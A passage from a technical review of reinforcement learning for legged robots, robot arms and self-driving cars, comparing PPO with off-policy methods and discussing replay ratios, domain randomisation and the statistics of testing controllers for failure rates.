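Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 10 per cent gives a score of 2.2, and raising it by 20 per cent gives 2.4. Raising it by 50 per cent still gives 2.4, so there is no benefit in going beyond 20 per cent. For an action with a negative advantage, the score stops improving once its probability has dropped by 20 per cent. Even with clipping, updates for other samples can still raise an action's probability by more than 20 per cent.

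The program splits the batch into minibatches, goes through it a few times, and discards it.

Discarding data is practical when simulators produce it quickly. In *Bridging the Gap*, a comparison of SAC and PPO on legged robots, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel. In each round, every robot acts for 24 steps of 0.02 seconds, about half a second in total, and together they produce 196,608 transitions, or 66 minutes of robot time. All 800 rounds produce about 36 days of experience. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) measured about 380,000 steps a second for a simulated G1 on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 196,608 transitions take about half a second to generate.

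PPO became the standard algorithm for robots trained this way. According to the 15-minute training study by Seo and colleagues, it is often the only algorithm that widely used training software supports, largely because it is easy to scale with parallel simulators. Sabatini and colleagues report that standard SAC had consistently failed to match PPO in this setting.

### How often each method reuses its data

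The replay ratio follows from three settings:

$$\text{replay ratio} = \frac{\text{updates per round} \times \text{minibatch size}}{\text{new transitions per round}}$$

DDPG made one update on 64 transitions after every step, so it used each transition about 64 times on average. PPO's original settings for simulated control, from 2017, were batches of 2,048 steps, ten passes over each batch and minibatches of 64. Each pass had 32 minibatches, so PPO made 320 updates per batch, or about 0.16 per step, and used each transition ten times.

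*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists FastTD3's settings for several collections of simulated tasks. A round here is one step in every simulator. The table compares these settings with those of Sabatini and colleagues and of FlashSAC.

| Method and setting | New transitions per round | Updates per round | Minibatch | Uses of each transition | Updates per 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
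| DDPG, 2015 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 1,000 |
| PPO, 2017 | 2,048 | 320 | 64 | 10 | 156 |
| PPO, Sabatini and colleagues | 196,608 | 20 | 49,152 | 5 | 0.1 |
| SAC, Sabatini and colleagues | 196,608 | 200 | 8,192 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| FastTD3, walking in IsaacLab | 4,096 | 4 | 32,768 | 32 | 1.0 |
| FastTD3, MuJoCo Playground | 1,024 | 2 | 32,768 | 64 | 2.0 |
| FastTD3, HumanoidBench | 128 | 2 | 32,768 | 512 | 15.6 |
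| FlashSAC, parallel simulators | 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 | 2.0 |

FlashSAC uses each transition about four times, fewer than either version of PPO. FastTD3's replay ratio varies sixteenfold between sets of tasks. The term "off-policy" therefore describes which data a method can learn from, but indicates little about how often the method reuses them. To find that out, an assessor has to ask for the three settings.

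### What frequent updates do to the critic

The critic's errors can grow when a high replay ratio comes from frequent updates. If the critic overrates an action that the robot has never tried in some state, training can correct the error only after the policy tries that action and new data arrive. The more updates happen before then, the further the error can spread.

Frequent updates can also make a network fit its early data too closely and lose some of its ability to learn from later data. *FastDSAC* (2026), a separate paper from Xue and colleagues' work of the same short title, describes this loss of "plasticity" as a risk of higher update rates in massively parallel training. It cites methods that train a larger group of critics as one remedy.

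DDPG and FastTD3 both use each transition 64 times in the MuJoCo Playground settings, but FastTD3 does so with about 500 times fewer updates per transition because its minibatches are 512 times larger. If the samples were independent, averaging over 512 times as many would cut the random error in each update by a factor of about 23. Seo and colleagues suggest in the FastTD3 paper that the low update rate reduces early overfitting, and that varied data from parallel simulators make large minibatches more stable. They found that more updates per step tended to improve sample efficiency but lengthened training.

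Kim and colleagues went further by combining infrequent updates with a network of 2.5 million parameters, about ten times larger than usual for off-policy methods. They capped the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients to keep critic errors from growing unchecked. In their tests, training converged faster with fewer updates and larger networks.

### Fifteen minutes of training on one graphics card

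In the 15-minute study, Seo and colleagues trained the G1 and T1 on a single RTX 4090 to follow walking commands on flat and rough ground. FastSAC and FastTD3 learned the task in about 15 minutes, while PPO took much longer. The simulator pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds in the ordinary tasks and every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version, or at least six times in a 20-second episode. FastSAC and FastTD3 still learned quickly there, but PPO struggled.

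The breadth of the replay data may have helped. When Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand with FlashSAC, a million transitions from its replay buffer covered a much wider range of situations than a million produced by its final policy. A walking robot's buffer would likewise contain stumbles from earlier versions of the policy, which could help it learn to recover from pushes. Neither study isolated this effect.

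An earlier version of FastSAC had been unstable, and off-policy training needed several adjustments before it worked at this scale. Seo and colleagues limited each joint's actions to its physical range, normalised the signals inside the networks, and started with less random exploration. They also found that averaging the two critics' estimates worked better than taking the lower one, which is how TD3 corrects for overestimation. Earlier FastTD3 experiments had generally favoured the lower estimate, but those networks lacked the normalisation.

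Sabatini and colleagues identified another source of instability. Simulators stop an episode at a time limit even if the robot is walking well, and a critic that treats the stop as a fall learns that good walking leads to no further reward. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97, steady walking has a value of about 33, but the critic's target is only 1 when a time limit is treated as a fall. Their version of SAC stores the state just before the simulator resets, so that the critic can estimate the reward that would have followed.

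Both groups of controllers worked on physical robots. The FastTD3 paper reports deploying an off-policy controller on a full-size humanoid, a T1 with its arms and waist fixed, and tentatively describes this as the first documented case. In the later study, FastSAC controlled all of the G1's joints, and the robot completed a dance of more than two minutes, lifted a box and pushed an object.

Several 2026 papers built on these results. Kim and colleagues report that a real G1 walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of FlashSAC training, compared with three hours for PPO. Learning to climb 15-centimetre stairs took about four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Their main text describes the reward coefficients as identical, but the appendix lists different weights for the two methods. For example, PPO's reward includes a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early, and FlashSAC's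 does not. Because the training recipes differ in more than the algorithm, the algorithm may account for only part of the gap. *QF3* (2026) trains a more flexible type of policy with the FastTD3 recipe. Its final reward for following velocity commands was within about 4 per cent of FastTD3's, and its controllers also ran on a real G1.

### Where PPO does better

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and TD3 in simulation on an H1, a larger Unitree humanoid. The robot had to imitate 13 recorded motions, and each algorithm was run with five seeds per motion. All three used the same reward and the same settings file. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps out of a possible 1,000 for all three, so PPO's higher return came mainly from earning more reward per step.

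Sabatini and colleagues found that their modified SAC matched PPO's reward on four-legged robots and exceeded it on humanoids, but PPO needed less wall-clock time and its results varied less between seeds. Differences in training setup may explain why this seems to contradict the 15-minute result. Sabatini and colleagues gave SAC larger networks than PPO, a lower learning rate and ten times as many updates per round. They also kept reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO, while Seo and colleagues wrote a shorter set of rewards for use with all three algorithms.

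The choice of reward can decide a comparison between PPO and an off-policy method. In the FastTD3 paper, Seo and colleagues trained the G1 with a reward tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the controller unfit for a real robot. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 walked smoothly, but PPO trained slowly and then walked too slowly to be useful. Using the same reward for both methods can favour the one it was tuned for, while using different rewards makes it hard to tell whether the algorithm or the reward caused a difference in results.

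The advantage of off-policy training also depends on the robot. Kim and colleagues found FlashSAC only slightly better than PPO for four-legged robots and simple grippers, but much better for humanoids and robot hands with many joints. The evidence supports using off-policy methods to train humanoids quickly, but it doesn't show that either type of method produces safer controllers.

### Domain randomisation

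A simulator's masses, friction and motors never exactly match the real robot's. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying them during training, so that the policy has to cope with a range of simulated robots. If the range is wide enough, the real robot may behave much like one of them. In symbols, with $\xi$ standing for a random draw of the physics and disturbances and $R(\pi, \xi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ then collects, training seeks

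$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[R(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Seo and colleagues varied the robots' mass, friction and motor response in the walking tasks, delayed their actions, and pushed them. They also shifted the G1's centre of mass. Al-Hafez and colleagues give exact ranges for the controllers they trained for real robots:

- sudden changes in velocity of up to 0.5 metres per second, every 1 to 3 seconds
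- a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2
- a shift in the pelvis's centre of mass of up to 5 centimetres along each axis
- a constant error of up to 0.02 radians in each measured joint angle, plus random noise

An assessor can use these ranges to see what the training covered and as a first draft of the operational design domain. But training maximises an average over the ranges, which gives rare combinations little weight. Suppose a robot always falls halfway through an episode when friction is below 0.4 and its centre of mass is more than 4 centimetres too far back. If the simulator draws both values evenly and independently, this happens in about one episode in 90. The falls would reduce the average return by only about half a per cent, so training would only weakly favour a policy that prevents them. Testers should therefore run many episodes with rare combinations like this one.

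Randomisation also can't correct a flaw that every simulated copy shares. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (Wang, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated human sprinter with a variant of TD3. A contact point under the heel gave the runner unrealistic leverage, and policies exploited it until the researchers raised the point and reduced its friction. Before that correction, even a thousand simulated episodes without a failure would have supported a technique that no real runner could use.

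When a controller works on a real robot, randomisation is part of the reason. Xue and colleagues, whose controllers also walked on a real G1, attribute this to both their algorithm and the existing randomisation set-up. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that one training algorithm is better than another.

### What reward curves and demonstrations leave out

The published evidence for these controllers consists mainly of reward curves from simulation and demonstrations with real robots. For walking, the curves in the 15-minute study show how well the robot follows its commanded velocity. That is a sensible measure of training progress, but it can hide falls. If a robot falls halfway through one episode in 100 and otherwise walks perfectly, its average return drops by 0.5 per cent. The 4 per cent gap between QF3 and FastTD3 could therefore come from falls halfway through 8 per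 cent of episodes, or from slightly less accurate walking without any falls.

Average episode length is more informative but still ambiguous. An average of 900 steps out of 1,000, as in the comparison by Al-Hafez and colleagues, could mean that one robot in ten fails immediately and the rest finish, or that every robot fails around step 900. An assessor would want to know how many failures occurred, when and why.

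A high return can also come from behaviour that nobody intended. In a simulated basketball task, Xue and colleagues' policy learned to bounce the ball off the robot's torso instead of using its hands, and collected about 1,030 points. Under the FastTD3 policy, the robot attempted a more natural catch, hit the ball and fell over, but still collected about 500. Sabatini and colleagues also saw G1 controllers earn high rewards while moving unnaturally.

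A few very bad runs can distort an average over seeds. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that a small number of PPO runs ended with errors 50 to 500 times larger than those of a typical run, so they plotted medians to keep these runs from dominating the graph. Like the interquartile mean, a median is useful for comparisons but hides the worst runs.

The demonstrations concern individual controllers. Seo and colleagues marked the points on their training curves at which they saved the controllers they deployed on real robots, but each curve describes several runs, not the saved controller alone. A two-minute dance involves thousands of joint commands but is only one trial, and if a controller succeeds in its only trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 95 per cent. Videos show that a movement is possible on the real robot, but estimating a fall rate requires repeated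 attempts and a count of every failure.

In one experiment, Al-Hafez and colleagues did count failures. They trained controllers for two robots with a method that learns a model of the physics, using three seeds for each robot, and had every controller imitate the same 40 recorded motions once in simulation. The three G1 controllers failed on two, none and one of the motions, and the three for the X2 Ultra, a humanoid from AgiBot, failed on one, none and none. The researchers switched off the pushes, noise and other randomisation for these tests, so the results measure how well the controllers imitated motion under ideal conditions. A perfect score on this fixed list of motions also does not bound the failure rate on others.

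Before running a controller on a real robot, the same researchers confirm that the exported software reproduces the observations and actions from training, then test it on a simulated robot through the real robot's communication system. On the X2 Ultra, the software also damps the motors if sensor data are out of date, a joint passes its limit or the pelvis tilts beyond about 60 degrees. These checks catch installation errors and limit some kinds of damage, but they do not measure how often the robot falls.

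For a robot that will walk near people, the missing measurements include falls per hour of operation, the push strength at which falls become common, and the force with which the robot hits the ground or a bystander. Researchers could measure the first two in simulation with their existing tools, then check a sample of the results on real robots.

### Testing controllers that take minutes to retrain

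Fast training suits how engineers develop these robots. They train a controller in simulation, try it on the robot, correct whatever the simulator got wrong, and train again. At 15 minutes per run, one graphics card can produce 32 controllers in an eight-hour day, and each needs its own tests.

Simulation is fast enough for a developer to run the full test on every version of a controller. Supporting a claim of at most one fall in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 episodes without a fall, or 30 million steps at 20 seconds per episode and 50 steps a second. At the simulator speed that Al-Hafez and colleagues measured, the physics would take about 80 seconds, though running the policy and simulating rough ground would add to this. The same test on one real robot would take a week of continuous walking, so the developer has to choose which versions to test on hardware.

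Cheap retraining also makes it easier to pass a test by luck. Suppose that a controller falls in 1 per cent of episodes and the test requires 200 episodes without a fall. Its chance of passing is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. If the developer trains 20 such controllers, which takes five hours, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{20} \approx 0.94$$

The controller that passes is no better than the other 19, and it would fail a second test with fresh episodes 87 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried, and use new test conditions whenever the developer retrains after a failed final test.

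Faster training can also produce better evidence by making repeated runs practical. Training 20 controllers with different seeds would show how much the fall rate varies between runs, which few of these papers had time to measure when each run took many hours. At the training times Kim and colleagues report for flat ground, 20 runs in sequence would take about 60 hours with PPO and under seven with FlashSAC.

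## Training on the machine itself, from Wayve's car to robot arms

Simulated robots can fall thousands of times without damage. A developer who trains on a real machine usually has only one, and each failure wears it out a little. A person also has to stay nearby to stop it. In 2018 Wayve, a self-driving company in Cambridge, England, trained a car this way in 15 minutes with DDPG. Several groups have since used off-policy methods to teach real robot arms to assemble computers and furniture, often with perfect test scores.

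### Wayve's experiment

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car. Ten times a second, the policy received the image from a roof camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and returned a steering command and a target speed. All training ran on a computer in the car.

The reward was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The return therefore grew with the distance covered before an intervention, and nobody had to measure where the lane was. Kendall and colleagues point out that a car could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres under this reward, and that it learns less from interventions as they become rarer. The return also depends on the driver's judgement, because a nervous driver takes over sooner.

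The researchers chose DDPG's settings on simulated country roads, then trained the networks from random parameters in a real car on a 250-metre private road. The safety driver controlled the experiment with four commands. In a "train" episode, the program added exploration noise to the actions and updated the networks afterwards. A "test" episode ran the policy without noise or updates. "Undo" restored the networks to their state before the last episode, and "done" ended the experiment. The driver used "undo" when an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another driver needing the road. "Undo" also worked on tests, so an assessor would want rules for which tests the driver may discard, written before testing starts.

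Testing without noise mattered because the noise was large. With the simulator settings and a mean of zero, it followed

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.6\,x_t + 0.4\,\epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is a standard normal random number. Its typical size is 0.44. If the program added it on the same scale as the steering command, which ran from −1 to 1, that is almost half of full lock. The researchers adjusted the noise for the real car and describe the choice as a compromise. Wider noise explores more, but a safety driver can more easily anticipate narrow noise that returns quickly to zero.

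| Controller | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in test | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 | 7.35 |
| Driving straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 | 22.7 |
| DDPG from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| DDPG from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | no intervention |

The compressed-image version had an extra network that reduced each picture to a short list of numbers. The program trained this network during the experiment, starting with five episodes of random driving. If the 195.5 metres include all the training runs, at least 54 metres of the test route were new to the car.

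### How often the car reused its data

Kendall and colleagues made 250 updates between episodes, each on 64 transitions. They don't give a replay ratio, but a few assumptions lead to a rough one. Suppose that the car averaged 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second), stored one transition for each of its ten decisions a second, and made the full 250 updates after all 11 episodes:

$$\text{replay ratio} \approx \frac{11 \times 250 \times 64}{(195.5 / 2.8) \times 10} \approx 250$$

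At an average of 5 km/h, the car would have stored twice as many transitions, and the ratio would be about 125. The researchers also skipped updates in early episodes to favour exploration. If they skipped the first five, the two estimates fall to about 140 and 70. For the raw-pixel version, with updates after all 35 episodes, the same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 260 to 520.

The original DDPG settings used each transition about 64 times, so Wayve probably reused its data more. These are averages, and the program drew more often from transitions that the critic had predicted badly. The heavy reuse added little time, since a round of updates took about 25 seconds and the driver needed about 10 seconds to return the car to the lane anyway. The car moved for only one to two and a half minutes of the 15 minutes of training.

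### What 250 metres prove

The $3/n$ rule also works for distance if interventions happen independently at a constant rate. After 250 metres without an intervention, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/250 per metre, or about one intervention every 83 metres. The run therefore doesn't show that the car could average much more than 83 metres between interventions.

This still shows that the car had learned something, because a car that needed an intervention every 22.7 metres, like the one driving straight ahead, would complete the road cleanly about once in 60,000 attempts. The test is much weaker evidence of a difference between the two learned controllers, because a car that needed an intervention every 143 metres, like the raw-pixel version, would still have a 17 per cent chance of a clean run.

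Kendall and colleagues also reported each model's best performance, and trained until the test reward stopped rising. In five test runs, a car with the same 143-metre average would have a 62 per cent chance of completing at least one without an intervention. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables, similarly chose saved policies by their scores on the evaluation runs. It described the resulting figures as optimistic and warned readers not to treat them as a separate validation.

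To support a claim of at most one intervention in 10 km, the Twizy would have to drive 30 km without an intervention. That is 120 trips along the road, or three hours at 10 km/h. The result would apply only to that road in similar conditions.

Other researchers later made the experiment cheaper to repeat. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020), miniature cars learned to drive around three small tracks using a camera image and their speed. An episode ended whenever a car left the track. Existing algorithms learned the task in under five minutes of interaction.

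### Why real hardware favours off-policy training

The PPO set-up that Sabatini and colleagues used for simulated walking robots collects 196,608 transitions before each round of updates. A single robot arm that acts ten times a second would need about five and a half hours to collect that many, and the study's 800 rounds would take six months. The batches could be smaller, but PPO would still discard each one after use.

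Off-policy methods have produced working controllers with much less data. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues used their system, HIL-SERL, to train an arm to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard with 32,000 transitions, or 53 minutes of motion. HIL-SERL also learns from a human operator's actions, which a replay buffer can store alongside the robot's own. PPO cannot use the operator's actions in the same way, because it assumes that the policy from before the update chose each action.

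In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) call this ability to mix data essential to their system, whose buffer combines actions from a pretrained model, the policy in training and a human operator. They make five updates for each new piece of data because robot time is scarce.

On-policy training on a real robot is possible when the policy already performs well. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trained policies to imitate humans, then improved them repeatedly with stored data, and finished with a short on-policy stage. Average success across eight tasks rose from 68 per cent after imitation to 92 per cent with stored data and 100 per cent after the final stage. That stage took 39.5 of the project's roughly 97 hours of data collection, so gathering fresh data can take a long time even when a policy already succeeds in about nine attempts out of ten.

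### Robot arms that learn from corrections

HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading toward a bad outcome. The program stores demonstrations and corrections in one buffer and the robot's experience, including the corrections, in another. It draws half of each training batch from each buffer. A separate network processes the camera images and outputs a reward when the task appears complete.

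Luo and colleagues trained controllers for most tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours. Training took six hours for fitting a timing belt, a task that needs two arms and involves a part that bends unpredictably. The final controllers succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, and assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten trials. Policies trained by imitation on similar amounts of human data succeeded about half the time on average.

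The corrections were essential for some tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this comparison. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. It did flip an object in a pan every time.

A half-trained policy could damage the parts by pressing too hard, so HIL-SERL limits the force in a lower-level controller that runs 1,000 times a second. That controller acts like a spring and a damper between the arm and the position that the policy requests. If it treats the target as never more than a distance $\Delta$ away, the force from the spring and damper stays below

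$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta f$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ the damping and $f$ the control frequency. The second term covers the worst case, in which the error swings from one limit to the other within a single cycle. This bound doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so an assessor need not check it again after every update. It doesn't cover the two fastest tasks, flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where the policy commands forces directly.

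### What a perfect score proves

If a controller succeeds in all of 100 trials, the $3/n$ rule puts its failure rate at no more than 3 per cent. HIL-SERL inserts a memory card in 4.8 seconds on average, so a machine working without pauses would make 750 attempts an hour. A perfect score in 100 trials therefore cannot rule out about 22 failures an hour. Lowering the bound to one failure in 1,000 would require 3,000 trials without a failure. That would take four hours plus the time for resets, which is practical for such a short task.

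More recent papers have also reported perfect scores, often with fewer trials per controller. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and has already been trained on many robot tasks. They improved the model with off-policy training and human corrections, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials on each of eight tasks.

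| System | Robot data per task | Successes for one controller | 95% upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, 12 separate tasks | 1 to 6 hours of training | 100 of 100 | 3% |
| HIL-SERL, whole IKEA shelf | three combined policies | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| RL-100, most controllers | about 14 hours on average | 50 of 50 | 6% |
| RL-100, faster towel-folding controller | about 14 hours on average | 250 of 250 | 1.2% |
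| EXPO-FT, eight tasks | 14 to 35 minutes | 30 of 30 | 10% |

The times are not directly comparable because RL-100's times include demonstrations, while EXPO-FT's exclude both the data used to train the original model and the demonstrations used to prepare it for each task.

In RL-100, Lei and colleagues report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. But those trials cover 15 controllers, because the researchers tested two versions of the policy for most tasks, and most controllers had only 50 trials. As with Hossny and colleagues' pooled episodes, the bound from the combined trials does not apply to any one controller. Lei and colleagues also ran an orange-juicing robot in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. If failures come at a constant rate, this gives an upper bound of one failure every 2.3 hours.

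These results also come from a narrow range of starting positions. HIL-SERL's memory-card trials varied the arm's starting position within a range of 4 cm and its angle within 6 degrees. The settings for three other tasks list no randomisation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary conditions extensively or test in unstructured environments.

Dong and colleagues later trained HIL-SERL on four of their own tasks, with much more varied starting positions, and it averaged only 5.5 successes in 30 attempts. However, this was after 14 to 18 minutes of robot data per task, while the original HIL-SERL policies trained for at least an hour. With more data, its successes in 30 attempts rose from 0 to 27 at picking up a cube and from 1 to 13 at a pool shot. The original perfect scores may well be accurate for the conditions Luo and colleagues tested, but they are poor predictors of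 performance elsewhere.

RL-100 measures this effect more directly because the researchers changed the conditions without retraining. Average success fell from 100 to 90 per cent across six variations. It stayed at 100 per cent when they changed the surface under a pushed block, but fell to 80 per cent when they put other objects in the way or used an unfamiliar towel.

How testers judge success also affects the result. During training, HIL-SERL and EXPO-FT both use automatic success detectors that are about 95 per cent accurate or better. Dong and colleagues had a person judge the final trials. A detector that is wrong 5 per cent of the time could not by itself confirm a failure rate of 3 per cent.

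### The supervisor's influence

When a controller trains on the machine itself, the operator becomes part of the training process. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly making long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because they cause the critic to overestimate returns and make training unstable. The current policy may be unable to finish the task from a state where an expert could.

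*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of corrections strongly affects how quickly HIL-SERL learns. The researchers' written procedure for the operator includes demonstrating the whole task in the first three to five episodes and again after five failures in a row. They acknowledge that people can't follow it exactly, and they used the same operator throughout for consistent comparisons. Another operator could produce a different controller from the same code and seed, so a technical file should record who made the corrections and what instructions they had.

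Newer systems automate some of this work. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program makes the corrections using a single demonstration. The system reached a 100 per cent success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL across five tasks, with a higher average success rate. But the operator also stops the robot when it is about to do damage, and *UniIntervene++* (2026), the successor to *UniIntervene*, keeps the human override as a separate safety layer.

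In Xu and colleagues' system, the supervisor corrects the robot, labels each episode as a success or failure, and decides when the pretrained model should hand over to the new policy for the hardest part of the task. The system can learn when to hand over, but then that also needs testing. Xu and colleagues first ran 50 trials per task that began just before the hardest part. Success rates were lower when the robot had to do the whole task, because errors in the earlier steps left it in less favourable positions.

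Training can also produce movements that no supervisor demonstrated. When Xu and colleagues' robot failed to insert an Ethernet plug on the first try, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until the plug went in. This made it faster than the human operators, but a tester would need to check the force on the socket as well as the success rate.

### Controllers that change between trials

Neither training episodes nor the success curves that robotics researchers publish can count as tests of the final controller. HIL-SERL's curves average the last 20 episodes, which mixes several versions of the policy, and some of those episodes succeeded because a person helped. An assessor can count only tests like those in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which applies a newer correction method to five tasks and evaluates the final policies separately, without human intervention.

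In off-policy systems, the assessor also needs to know which networks the developer froze, because an update to the critic alone can change how some robots behave. DDPG doesn't need its critic after training, but EXPO-FT's controller uses its critic for every decision. The large model proposes several actions, a small network suggests a limited adjustment to each, and the robot carries out whichever version the critic scores highest. HIL-SERL similarly uses a critic to decide when to open or close the gripper.

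Some developers want the policy to keep changing after installation. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), the system uses the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots to improve a single policy that all of them run. The policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. Each new version again starts with no test record, but a fleet can test it faster than one robot could. Sixteen robots would finish 3,000 four-minute trials in about 12.5 hours if nothing needed resetting.

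### Getting more from a few real trials

Testers often watch the results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. With an ordinary statistical test, this produces too many false alarms. Checking five times at equal intervals, with a 5 per cent threshold each time, raises the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks, so the tester can stop at any time.

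A simple version for one controller works like this. To test whether it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 after every success and by 0.1 after every failure. If the true success rate were exactly 90 per cent, the score would stay the same on average:

$$0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$$

If the controller's true success rate is 90 per cent or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The score reaches 20 after 32 successes in a row. A fixed test needs only 29, but a controller that fails once fails the test, and the tester can't simply add more trials. In the sequential test, a controller with one failure can still pass after 57 trials.

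*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) applies this idea to comparisons between two robot policies. Its test, STEP, uses few trials when one policy is much better and more when they are close, while limiting the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores more detailed than success or failure, which can further reduce the number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential tests to rank policies. Such methods could help a developer choose among trained versions of a controller.

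Simulation can also add to a small number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference, which measures the simulator's error on a random sample of cases and corrects for it. Testers simulate many set-ups and run some of them on the real robot as well. If $f(X)$ is the simulated result for set-up $X$ and $Y$ is the real one, the estimated success rate is

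$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average over $N$ simulations, and the second is the correction from $n$ paired trials. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 92 per cent of 1,000 simulations. Testers then run 50 further set-ups both in simulation and in reality. The robot succeeds in 46 of the simulated trials and 43 of the real ones, and the results differ only in three set-ups where it succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 86 per cent. Its standard error is about 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the 50 real trials alone, so the simulations add about as much precision as another 50 real trials would.

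The gain depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree on individual set-ups, so the simulated copies must closely match the real ones. A different paper also titled *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) builds these copies with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs scenes from images. It calculates separate confidence intervals for the simulated average and the correction, then adds them so that the combined interval is valid for small samples.

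The method helps much less with near-perfect controllers. If a robot succeeds in all 1,000 simulations and all 50 paired real trials, the correction is zero. But the real robot could still fail in up to 6 per cent of the set-ups where the simulator predicts success, because only the 50 real trials can reveal such failures. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about the same as without the simulations.

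## Driving policies trained by self-play in simulation

Wayve's car only had to follow a lane. On a public road, it would also have to deal with other drivers, whose next move often depends on what the car does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy for such traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained it with PPO entirely in simulation, without recordings of human driving.

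The researchers train the policy by self-play, in which a program learns by interacting with copies of itself, as chess and Go programs have. In their simulator, GigaFlow, every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian runs the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

### One policy for every road user

GigaFlow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, and each world has up to 150 road users. Its eight maps come from CARLA, an open driving simulator, and have 136 km of drivable lanes. Random stretching and mirroring turn them into 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place and must reach one or more goals.

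The policy's inputs are the vehicle's own state, points along the lanes and road edges, the traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users. They don't include camera images or the other road users' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds the policy picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

Reaching a goal earns 1 point. There are penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, and small rewards for keeping to the lane. The collision penalty is

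$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|)$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 3 that the simulator draws at random for each road user in each episode. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most careless driver 1 point, the same as it earns for reaching a goal, and costs the most careful driver 4. The red-light penalty varies from 0 to 1 in the same way.

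Each driver observes only its own coefficients. One network therefore learns many driving styles and has to cope with other drivers whose styles it can't observe. An engineer can then select a cautious style by setting the coefficients, without retraining. In the simulator, up to 5 per cent of road users are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

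These penalties discourage bad driving but do not rule it out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 seconds because a policy that maximises discounted reward can do better by running a long light than by waiting. Suppose the expected return after passing the light is 3 and the penalty for running it is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, waiting 10 seconds lowers the return by about 0.1, but waiting a minute lowers it by 0.54, more than the penalty. The researchers report that the trained policy nevertheless waited at much longer lights in other simulators.

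### Discarding most of the data

A full training run covers a trillion transitions, or 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the run at under $8,000.

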